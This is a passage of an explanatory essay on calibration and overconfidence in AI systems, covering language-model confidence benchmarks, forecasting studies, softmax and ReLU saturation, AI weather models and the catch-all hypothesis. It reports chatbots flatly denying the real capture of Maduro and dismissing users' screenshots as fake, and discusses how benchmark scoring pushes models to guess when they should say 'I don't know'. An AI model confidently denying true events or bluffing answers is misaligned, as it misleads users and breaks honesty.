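Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, they asked the models to guess the age at which an American of a given sex and current age would die, and to give the probability that the guess was correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The real probabilities came from American life tables.

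When guesses had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, and the real probability was 9.6%. When they had to be within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The real probability rose by 82 percentage points between the hardest version and the easiest, while confidence rose by only 46. The life tables were probably in the training data of some of the models, but the pattern also appears in the answers that show no sign of this.

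A simple explanation is that confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy. If someone's confidence responds only partly to how hard a question is, it will be too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones, even without vanity or wishful thinking. The noise matters most at the top of the scale. Suppose a person's evidence justifies 95% confidence in each of a large batch of answers, and the figures she reports scatter around that. She will report 100% for some answers because noise raised her figure, and about 5% of those answers will be wrong. Underconfidence cannot offset these errors, because nobody can be underconfident in an answer she has given a probability of 1.

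On the college reading test, where the questions were easy, o3 was underconfident by 22 percentage points on average. That average doesn't rule out overconfidence in its few most confident answers.

In the life-table task, the reasoning models' confidence followed the real probabilities much more closely than the chat models' did, with an average correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.48. The reasoning models also rounded less. About 61% of their figures were multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the chat models. A model that uses only multiples of 5% can't give a probability between 95% and 100%.

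### Newer models

All 11 of those models date from 2025 or earlier. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, most of them newer, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. Some are practically unanswerable, such as what color a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. Each question has four options, so someone who guesses at random and gives 25% as their confidence every time can expect a Brier score of 0.1875.

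Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both scoring 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, did worst with 0.367. Most of its confidence figures were either near 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident about spatial puzzles and the wording of well-known books. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question.

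One volunteer is weak evidence of how models compare with people, and the Brier score depends on both calibration and knowledge. The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7%, yet their Brier scores were almost equal, so the volunteer must have been better at judging which answers were likely to be wrong.

Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models to read values from pictures of charts and tables and then reason with them. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate but only 89.3% confident. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had tied for first place in ConfidenceBench, was 97.8% confident but right 84.3% of the time, so it was wrong about five times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol at nearly the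 same confidence. This was a small test by a single author at a company, with 102 answers per model to variants of 34 questions.

### Questions about the future

A model may have memorized the answer to a trivia question, but it can't have memorized the result of an election held after its training. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. All the questions resolved after the models' most recent training data ended on October 1, 2025. Nel instructed the models to be calibrated and explained what that meant.

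| Model | Average confidence | Right | Wrong when more than 90% confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 69% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 64% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79% | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 (extra-high reasoning) | 80% | 65% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82% | 66% | 32% |

A calibrated model would be wrong in fewer than 10% of the cases in the last column. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are based on fewer than 60 forecasts each, so the ranking of the models could easily change with more questions.

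Nel also reports much worse figures, probably because of a scoring mistake. In these figures, GPT-5.2 was right only 34% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more, and its ECE of 0.395 was the highest of the five models. Each model was supposed to give the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a figure below 50% only once, so it was apparently reporting its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. If it correctly answered "no" with 95% confidence, a program that treated the 95% as the probability of "yes" would count this as a bad miss. The same mistake may explain the study's conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration. The figures in the table above do not seem to have this problem.

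Other tests with real-world outcomes found less overconfidence. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked seven model versions for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win in football matches, and averaged their forecasts. The averages were roughly calibrated, with no consistent bias. This does not show that each model was calibrated, because averaging may have cancelled one model's overconfidence against another's underconfidence. The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. The outcome forecast as most likely happened 49.8% of the time in the group with the lowest ratings and 73.1% of the time in the group with the highest.

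The probabilities a language model gives can be less well calibrated than estimates based on its internal activity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The model was overconfident whenever it gave a probability above 50%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.093. A simple statistical model that used the forecaster's internal activity to predict whether its answers would be right had an ECE of 0.044, although it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

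### A model's forecasts of its own success

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model estimated its probability of settling each one, then spent almost three weeks trying to prove or disprove them. The researchers excluded 13, for instance because somebody had already solved the problem or the statement was faulty. On the remaining 87, the model's average stated probability of success was 61.7%. It solved 9 (10.3%).

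| Stated probability of success | Problems | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

Its probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 problems. If they had been right and the problems independent, the chance of solving 9 or fewer would have been about 1 in 10²⁴. Several problems had related proofs, so they were not independent, but no plausible correction for that would make the forecasts consistent with the result.

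The way the model chose the problems probably explains part of the gap. It looked for conjectures that it rated at 50% or more, and such a search picks out problems whose difficulty the model has underestimated, just as selecting answers rated at 100% picks out those that noise has pushed that high. This cutoff also meant that its average rating could not be below 50%, however hard the problems were. A list chosen by mathematicians might have produced a smaller gap. Solving nine open problems is impressive, but the model overestimated the number it would solve by 45.

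The probabilities were still useful for choosing which problems to try. If we pick one solved and one unsolved problem at random, there is about a 71% chance that the model gave the solved one the higher probability. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time could reasonably start with the highest-rated problems, provided she did not treat the probabilities as accurate.

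### AI forecasters that match or beat people

In February 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus (2026) announced that people were still better forecasters than AI models. It projected that the models would overtake its community by April and its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems were level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continually updated set of questions. On September 5, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

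The best of these systems come from small companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen. Some have language models from several developers research different parts of a question and debate the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the best systems.

"Level" here means the difference is too small to detect. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an earlier system, also described the system's results on ForecastBench as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' results. The superforecasters' figure was the median of about eight forecasts per question on ForecastBench, which the report describes as relatively easy. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches and says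 that AI forecasters are close to human performance but sometimes too confident in their own reasoning.

A forecaster can be certain and wrong a few times and still get a good Brier score, because the score penalizes those errors only slightly. ECE can't rule out such errors either, but it shows how far some strong forecasters still are from good calibration. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on about 2,100 forecasting questions. The trained model's overall accuracy score was slightly better than that of Claude Opus 4.5, the closest of the leading models in the comparison. Training cut its ECE from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of any of the leading models, so the best-calibrated forecaster in the test was still off by about 13 percentage points on average. In a version of the test where the models could see the current betting price, similar training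 cut the ECE from 0.099 to 0.065.

Most of these tests are too small to distinguish well between probabilities of 99% and 100%. In the Kalshi study, no model made many more than 110 forecasts with a confidence above 90%. Even with no errors in 110 forecasts, the rule of three allows an error rate of almost 3%. By the same rule, it would take about 3,000 claims made with certainty, all of them correct, to show that a forecaster's error rate on such claims is below 1 in 1,000.

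## How AI predictors become near-certain, and how they fail when the world changes

Some of the models in these tests gave wrong answers probabilities above 95%. Part of the reason is how neural networks produce probabilities. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by correcting the network's mistakes on examples.

### From scores to probabilities

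To decide whether a photo shows a swan, a network first calculates a score s, which can be any number. It then converts the score into a probability with the *sigmoid* function:

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

The score is the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 5 gives 99.3%, and 17 gives odds of about 24 million to 1. In exact arithmetic, e⁻ˢ is above 0 for every finite score, so p is always below 1 and the sigmoid obeys Cromwell's rule.

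Computers round numbers, however. The largest number below 1 in the common 32-bit format is about 1 minus 60 billionths, so a program using it rounds p to exactly 1 once the score passes about 17. In the 16-bit formats that many AI systems use to save memory, this happens at a score of about 6 or 8, depending on the format. The 32-bit format can represent much smaller differences near 0, where a score of −80 still gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. A program can therefore preserve a tiny doubt by storing the probability of "not a swan" or by working with the score itself. Programmers usually calculate the log loss from the score because a probability rounded to 1 would make the penalty for a mistake infinite.

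When there are more than two classes, the network calculates a score z for each one and converts them all with the *softmax* function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)]

Scores of 5 for "swan", 2 for "goose" and 0 for "duck" give probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 1%. If all three scores double, the ranking stays the same, but "swan" rises to 99.7%. The probabilities of the listed classes always add up to 1, so a network shown a tractor has to divide all the probability among the three birds. It gives "something else" a probability of exactly 0, just as the election forecaster did with her two candidates.

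Training pushes the scores up. The usual procedure minimizes the log loss on photos with *hard labels*, which mark each photo as either "swan" or "not a swan". The loss on a swan photo is lowest at p = 1, which would require an infinite score. Each correction raises the score in proportion to 1 − p, so the corrections shrink as p rises but never reach zero. Once the network classifies every training photo correctly, doubling the weights in its last layer would double all the scores and lower the loss without changing any answers.

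The log loss is strictly proper, so it might seem surprising that it leads to overconfidence. But a large network can fit its training examples perfectly, and on those examples a probability of 1 is the right one. The trouble starts with new photos. Suppose the network is right about every training photo and 95% of new ones, and always has the same score in favor of its answer:

| Score for the chosen answer | Probability | Log loss per training photo | Log loss per new photo |
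| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.9 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.50 |
| 17 | 99.999996% | 0.00000004 | 0.85 |

Only the top row is calibrated for new photos, but training moves the network toward the bottom row. Engineers limit this by penalizing large weights, or by stopping training when the loss on a separate set of photos begins to rise.

### Confidence far from the training data

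Suppose a network classifies birds as swans or geese by neck length alone, and its score for "swan" is 0.5 × (length in centimeters − 50). A 60 cm neck gives a probability of 99.3% for "swan", and a 40 cm neck gives 99.3% for "goose". A giraffe with a 180 cm neck is much less like the training data than either bird, but its score is 65, so a 32-bit program rounds the probability of "swan" to exactly 1.

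Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved a general version of this in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data* (2019). A ReLU is a simple unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Many image classifiers consist largely of such units. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Each unit follows one straight line for negative numbers and another for positive ones. The whole network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score follows a linear formula.
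2. Take almost any input and multiply it by larger and larger numbers. Because there are finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant rate. Unless the leading classes have identical formulas, one score pulls ahead of the others by an amount that grows with the distance.
4. The softmax turns this growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

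The theorem concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, and no real photo can be very far away because its pixels have a maximum brightness. But Hein and colleagues also measured high confidence on ordinary images from datasets that the networks had not been trained on.

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig traced part of the problem to using a single value for each weight. They showed that if a network keeps a range of plausible values instead, even for its last layer only, its confidence levels off below 1. In the neck example, suppose the multiplier follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The multiplier then has a 97.7% probability of being positive, and "swan" can't get a higher probability than that, however long the neck. The network still gives the giraffe a probability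 of almost 98% of being a swan.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the language models behind chatbots. Most of them rescale their internal activity to a standard size just before they calculate their final scores, so the scores cannot grow without limit in this way, and the models' overconfidence needs other explanations.

### What a language model's confidence refers to

A language model uses a softmax to choose its next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, from many thousands. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, the model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9. This is a probability about text, so part of the remaining 0.1 may belong to "The", as the start of "The capital is Canberra."

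A model's stated confidence is another step removed from the truth of its answer. When a model writes that it is "60%" sure, it chooses those characters the same way it chooses any others. It may have given a probability of 0.99 to writing "60%", which makes it nearly certain about what to write next, but not about Canberra. In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue that a language model has learned how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they do. All three work for a company that offers a different kind of model. Their point seems right for a model that has only learned to imitate text, but developers can also reward a model for giving accurate probabilities. Such training improved the calibration of the small forecasting model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

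Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, give a different explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can know only the ones it has read. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect a model trained only to imitate text to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. Their reasoning is related to the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of things seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen.

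A model could still answer "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that developers discourage this answer with the tests they use to compare models. Almost all the popular tests the researchers examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, its expected score is 72, with 28 wrong answers. A developer who picks the version with the highest score will pick the one that guesses. If each wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the guess had more than a 75% chance of being right.

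This is a better explanation of why models answer when they should decline than of why they sound so sure. A model could write "3 March, but I'm only 30% confident" and get the same point as for "3 March" alone, provided the grader ignores the stated confidence. But such a grader doesn't reward the model for making the 30% accurate.

### News from after the training data

*Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The simplest cause is the passage of time. A language model's training text ends at a date called its *knowledge cutoff*, but the world keeps changing after that.

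On January 3, 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Brian Barrett of Wired asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) quotes some of their answers. ChatGPT wrote, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims otherwise probably came from misinformation. Claude first replied that it had no such information, then searched the web and answered correctly.

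According to Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), ChatGPT kept denying the attack for most of the day. Users also reported that chatbots called screenshots of the news fakes or rumors. The naturalist was so certain that he dismissed the captain's black specimen in the same way.

In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blames the models themselves, which he describes as stuck in the time of their training. The version of ChatGPT that Wired tested had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, which fits this account. But when Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR concludes that the fault lay in the step that decides whether to search. Perplexity's spokesperson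 similarly told Wired that the question had been flagged as "likely fraud" and so received less computing power.

Marcus got a correct answer from ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about Barrett's test, and assumed that OpenAI had patched the problem. A system that searches for some questions and not others would look much the same from outside, and the companies don't disclose how their systems decide when to search. The search explanation seems better to me, since Claude got the news right once it had searched. But it doesn't explain the tone of the answers, because a model that hasn't searched can still say that its information is old.

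A model that gives a surprising event even a small probability can be persuaded by ordinary evidence. Suppose it starts with a credence of 1 in 1,000 that the United States has captured Maduro since its training ended. A user then asks about the capture, which is 100 times more likely if it happened than if it didn't. The credence rises to about 9%. If the user also shares a screenshot of a news site, and the screenshot is another 100 times more likely if the capture happened, independently of the question, the credence rises to about 91%. The exact figures are guesses, but with similar ones the model should take the capture seriously as a possibility after the question and believe it after the screenshot. Even at 9%, a search that takes a few seconds is well worth doing.

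All this evidence comes from a small number of questions by journalists and users. It shows that the failure happens, without showing how often.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A familiar kind of event can also occur at a size absent from a model's training data. Weather forecasting is a good place to study this, because physics offers a second way to make the same forecast. Traditional weather models solve equations for the movement of the atmosphere, which hold for record storms as well as ordinary ones, whereas AI weather models learn from past weather. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a neural network takes the state of the global atmosphere, predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, and then uses that prediction as the next starting point. The training data is about 40 years of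 reconstructed weather, in which a flood that strikes a given place once in a thousand years has only a 4% chance of appearing.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested what happens when the strongest storms are missing from an AI weather model's training data. They trained several versions of FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data, another excluded cyclones in Categories 3 to 5 (the three strongest) worldwide, and others excluded them only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers then used every version to forecast Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

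The version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them accurately, though it forecast global weather in general about as well as the other versions. A user who checked only its average accuracy would have had no warning of this failure, just as the turkey's 1,000 good meals gave it no warning.

The versions that lacked strong cyclones in just one ocean did better in that ocean because they could apply what they had learned from storms elsewhere. Smart Cities Dive (2026) quotes Pedram Hassanzadeh calling this an encouraging finding that "was not expected". He and his colleagues reached the same conclusion about the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast that rain up to eight days ahead, even though it was roughly twice the highest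 rainfall in the training data for the region. The review notes that an event unprecedented in one place may have precedents elsewhere in a global model's training data.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reports another success in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). In January 2025, a snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast broke records at several stations and had no clear counterpart in the training data. AIFS predicted it ten days ahead, earlier than the Centre's physics-based model. This is a single case chosen by the model's developer, which makes it much weaker evidence than an experiment that deliberately withholds storms from the training data.

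### Single forecasts of record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) checked existing models' forecasts of thousands of local heat, cold and wind records. The ECMWF's physics-based model, HRES, did better than the leading AI models. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

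However, this result depends partly on how forecasters are graded. All the models in the study were *deterministic*, which means that they give a single figure and no probabilities. Suppose a storm has a 10% chance of bringing 300 mm of rain and a 90% chance of bringing 20 mm. A model trained to minimize its average squared error will forecast the mean:

0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 20 = 48 mm

The AI model will never forecast a record of 200 mm or more, even if it has correctly learned that the chance is 10%. A physics-based model simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes forecast 300 mm and sometimes 20 mm. If the researchers look only at days when the record was broken, the AI model appears to have missed them all. But a model that forecast 300 mm every day would be perfect by this standard, because it ignores false alarms.

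*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the models' ranking depends on how their forecasts are scored. HRES tends to score better when only days with extreme weather are counted, while the AI models tend to score better when false alarms are penalized more than misses. The study concludes that all the models' forecasts contain similar amounts of information and differ mainly in calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses the same method to convert each model's single-value forecasts into probabilities before scoring them. The AI models GraphCast and FuXi then score best in most settings, and the ranking stays largely the same at record-breaking thresholds.

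This is a good defence of what the AI models have learned, but a weaker one of the forecasts they issue. Someone who reads "48 mm" on a screen will not know that it includes a 10% chance of a flood. Converting the figure into a probability requires a record of how earlier forecasts turned out, and that record is shortest for the most extreme weather.

Averaging also can't explain all of Sun and colleagues' result. They compared versions of the same model with the same training goal, so the difference on Category 5 storms must have come from the missing cyclones.

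### Ensembles and the remaining errors

Newer AI weather models are *probabilistic*. They produce an *ensemble*, a set of different forecasts for the same period, and the share of forecasts that contain an event serves as its probability. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, compared such models with the ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The AI models were better in every region and at every lead time studied, even for record-breaking heat. They missed fewer records and were better calibrated for extreme temperatures. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports similar results for most of the variables examined.

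These studies are evidence against the claim that AI models always fail beyond past records. But the records in these studies are mostly local, like the rain in Dubai, and the models' training data may have included comparable weather elsewhere. Researchers could test whether a probabilistic model can forecast something absent from all its training data by retraining one without strong cyclones, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet.

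*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 of them from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. It scored each forecast of a storm's position with a version of the log score. On the 41 storms from 2025 with enough data, one of the models, FGN, beat the ECMWF's physics-based ensemble about 90% of the time. FGN's average log loss was 12.13, compared with 13.06 for the ensemble, so it typically gave the storm's true position about 2.5 times as much probability. The advantage was smaller in the earlier years, when GenCast beat the ensemble on 68% of storms and FourCastNet 3 beat it on 58%.

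The models were worse at predicting how strong the storms would be. In 2025, FGN and a newer version of GenCast both underestimated peak winds for the first several days of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference data on average. The AI models may have this bias because ERA5, the reconstructed weather in their training data, also underestimates cyclone winds. Further training on better data did not remove it. For a coastal town or an insurer, this is the difficulty Taleb describes, because a forecast can correctly predict where a storm will hit and still misjudge how much damage it will do.

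Chalumeau and colleagues also found calibration errors in the ensembles. If an ensemble's forecasts are sorted from weakest to strongest wind, the observed wind should land equally often in each gap between them, but it landed in some gaps more often than others. The researchers tested only cyclones that formed, so the results don't measure how often the models predict storms that never form. They also mention another recent comparison in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the AI models.

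An ensemble can also produce false certainty by itself. If none of 50 forecasts contains a record wind, simple counting gives the record a probability of 0. By the rule of three, the model's own probability could still be as high as 6%. That figure doesn't account for any fault that all 50 forecasts share.

Rarity alone does not determine where AI models fail. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, compared the AI model Pangu-Weather with an ECMWF physics-based model on 104 storms in the northwest Pacific:

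| Path of the storm | Storms | Pangu-Weather's average position error, compared with the physics-based model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 83 | 13.5% smaller |
| Sudden turn | 14 | 9.4% larger |
| Loop | 7 | 32.9% smaller |

Pangu-Weather had its biggest advantage on loops, even though they were rarer than sudden turns. Xu and colleagues think that sudden turns depend on fine details in the core of a storm, which AI models reproduce poorly. With only 14 storms of one kind and 7 of the other, the difference could be partly due to chance.

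AI models also fail to reproduce the *butterfly effect*, the rapid growth of tiny differences in the weather. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues started physics-based forecasts from almost identical conditions, the differences between them grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In AI models they grew far more slowly. If the forecasts in an AI ensemble start from nearly identical conditions, they will therefore stay similar for too long and make the ensemble look more certain than it should. With larger starting differences, though, forecasts from the two kinds of model spread apart at similar rates.

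The researchers trace this to training data that leaves out small, fast processes. The same omission seems to make the forecasts more accurate. Pangu-Weather has versions that step forward 24 hours or 1 hour at a time. In the 1-hour version, small differences grow more like they do in physics-based models, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version.

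## Reserving probability for what the model leaves out

If none of the runs in a forecaster's ensemble produces a record wind, she can still give one a probability above 0 by reserving a little probability for whatever the ensemble has missed. She then has to decide how much to reserve and which outcomes should get it.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science have the same problem with theories. The probabilities of a list of rival theories add up to 1 only if the list is complete, and scientists can list only the theories somebody has thought of. *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints a 1962 discussion in which the British statistician George Barnard made this objection to assigning probabilities to hypotheses. In 1970, Abner Shimony named the missing entry the *catch-all hypothesis*, the claim that none of the theories on the list is true. When somebody proposes a new theory,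 it can take its probability from the catch-all, so it doesn't have to start at 0. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe the catch-all as a way of obeying Cromwell's rule.

They also report that Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a number. Wesley Salmon nevertheless used Shimony's remarks about the difficulty of science to argue for a fairly high number. Scientists choosing between theories have often not yet thought of the one that will eventually win. John Earman worried that later theories would get ever smaller probabilities. If the catch-all starts at 0.2 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the theories get 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, although being thought of later doesn't make a theory less likely to be true.

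Updating is even harder because Bayes' theorem requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and "something else is true" makes no definite predictions. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. All five tests are positive. This result is 3.2 million times more likely if the kitchen is careless, so if the inspector started at even odds, she is now 99.99997% sure that it is. But five positives would be surprising even from a careless kitchen, and she begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated.

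Suppose she had set aside 1% for "something else" beforehand. If "something else" had meant contaminated strips, which make every test positive, its probability would now be 98%. She couldn't have done this calculation before she thought of the strips, but she could have assumed that "something else" made all 32 possible patterns of positive and negative results equally likely. Its probability would then have risen from 1% to 66%, which would have given her a good reason to look for what went wrong, though it wouldn't have identified the cause.

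Many philosophers think nobody can sensibly give the catch-all a probability, because nobody knows what it contains. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that people can still know useful things about it. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and can think of only two possibilities, a novel and a collection of poems. If they know that the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, "something else" may well be the most likely of the three. This reply works well for judging how probable the catch-all is, but it helps less with judging what the catch-all predicts, which was the inspector's difficulty.

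### Learning of new possibilities

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that anyone can form an idea of all the other ways the world might be. They prefer a *subjective catch-all*, which stands only for the possibilities a person suspects she has left out. In their example, someone deciding whether to go to the beach gives 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to weather she hasn't thought of, such as mist.

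She can base the 0.2 on experience. If she has often overlooked something important in new or complicated situations, she should expect to do so again in similar ones. Steele and Stefánsson also ask her to consider what she will think once she knows what she missed. If she expects to give it a probability of 0.3 on average, she should already give the catch-all 0.3. (They make an exception for discoveries that would also distort her judgment.)

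The catch-all for unforeseen possibilities can determine a policymaker's decision. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might prefer the plan in every case she can describe and still reject it because of the cases she can't. To decide this way, she needs some idea of how likely the surprises are and how bad they would be. She might reason that past surprises from major new technologies have mostly been bad.

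Philosophers also disagree about what to do when a new possibility turns up. Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities the same, while Steele and Stefánsson argue that no general rule of this kind is right. The food inspector's case shows that preserving ratios works for hypotheses about the kitchen and the strips together, but fails for hypotheses about the kitchen alone. If the strips are fine, the odds that the kitchen is careless are still 3.2 million to 1. But contaminated strips provide no evidence about the kitchen, so once she allows for contamination, her overall odds that it is careless fall to about even.

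A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by adding "something else" to her list of *outcomes*. For example, "neither of the two leading candidates wins" is a definite claim, so she can count how often it came true in past elections and use a scoring rule to grade her forecast. The bird classifier could likewise have a fourth class for "none of these", trained on photos of tractors and giraffes, but it might still fail on a photo unlike any it was trained on.

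### Mixtures and caps

To hold back probability within a list of outcomes, a forecaster can mix the model's forecast with a broad alternative:

P(outcome) = (1 − ε) × P(outcome according to the model) + ε × P(outcome according to the alternative)

Here ε is a small weight. The engineer's correction for a flawed dam model had the same form, with ε at 1%. For a yes-or-no question, the alternative might be a probability of 50%. Setting ε to 0.2% then keeps the mixture between 0.1% and 99.9%.

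A *cap* keeps forecasts within the same limits by replacing anything beyond them with the limit itself.

| Model's probability | After a cap at 99.9% | After mixing in 50% with a weight of 0.2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 89.92% |
| 99% | 99% | 98.90% |
| 99.95% | 99.9% | 99.85% |
| 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The numbers are close, but the cap turns forecasts of 99.95% and 100% into the same number, while the mixture preserves their order. The mixture also keeps 99.8% of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so it can raise a forecast's log loss by at most about 0.002. If the model gave the actual outcome a probability of 0, the mixture's log loss is 6.9 instead of infinite.

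A forecaster who uses a mixture can also learn from surprises by updating its weights. Suppose the model gives an event a probability of one in a million, and it happens. The alternative had given it 50%, so by Bayes' theorem the alternative's weight rises from 0.2% to 99.9%, and the next forecast will be close to 50%. With a cap, the next forecast could again be 99.9% that the event won't happen. But moving to 50% may be an overreaction, and a forecaster with records of similar events would do better to use their frequency as the alternative.

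The forecasting site Metaculus, which uses a log score, accepts probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, while Good Judgment Open, which uses a Brier score, accepts 0% and 100%.

Machine-learning libraries cap the log loss, mainly to keep the arithmetic finite. PyTorch's standard function for yes-or-no predictions caps the loss on a single prediction at 100. Keras keeps probabilities at least one ten-millionth away from 0 and 1, which caps the loss at about 16. In scikit-learn, the cap is about 36 for 64-bit numbers. So the loss for a prediction of 100% that turns out false depends on the library. These caps affect only the calculation of the loss, so the user can still see "100%".

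### What a cap costs

Some probabilities are above 99.9%, such as the chance that a particular ticket loses in a lottery with ten million tickets and one winner. If a forecaster must give every ticket at least a 0.1% chance of winning, her probabilities imply an average of 10,000 winners. An insurer who correctly puts the yearly chance of a £100 million claim at one in a million should expect it to cost £100 a year. With a 0.1% minimum, the expected cost rises to £100,000 a year, and no customer would pay the premium.

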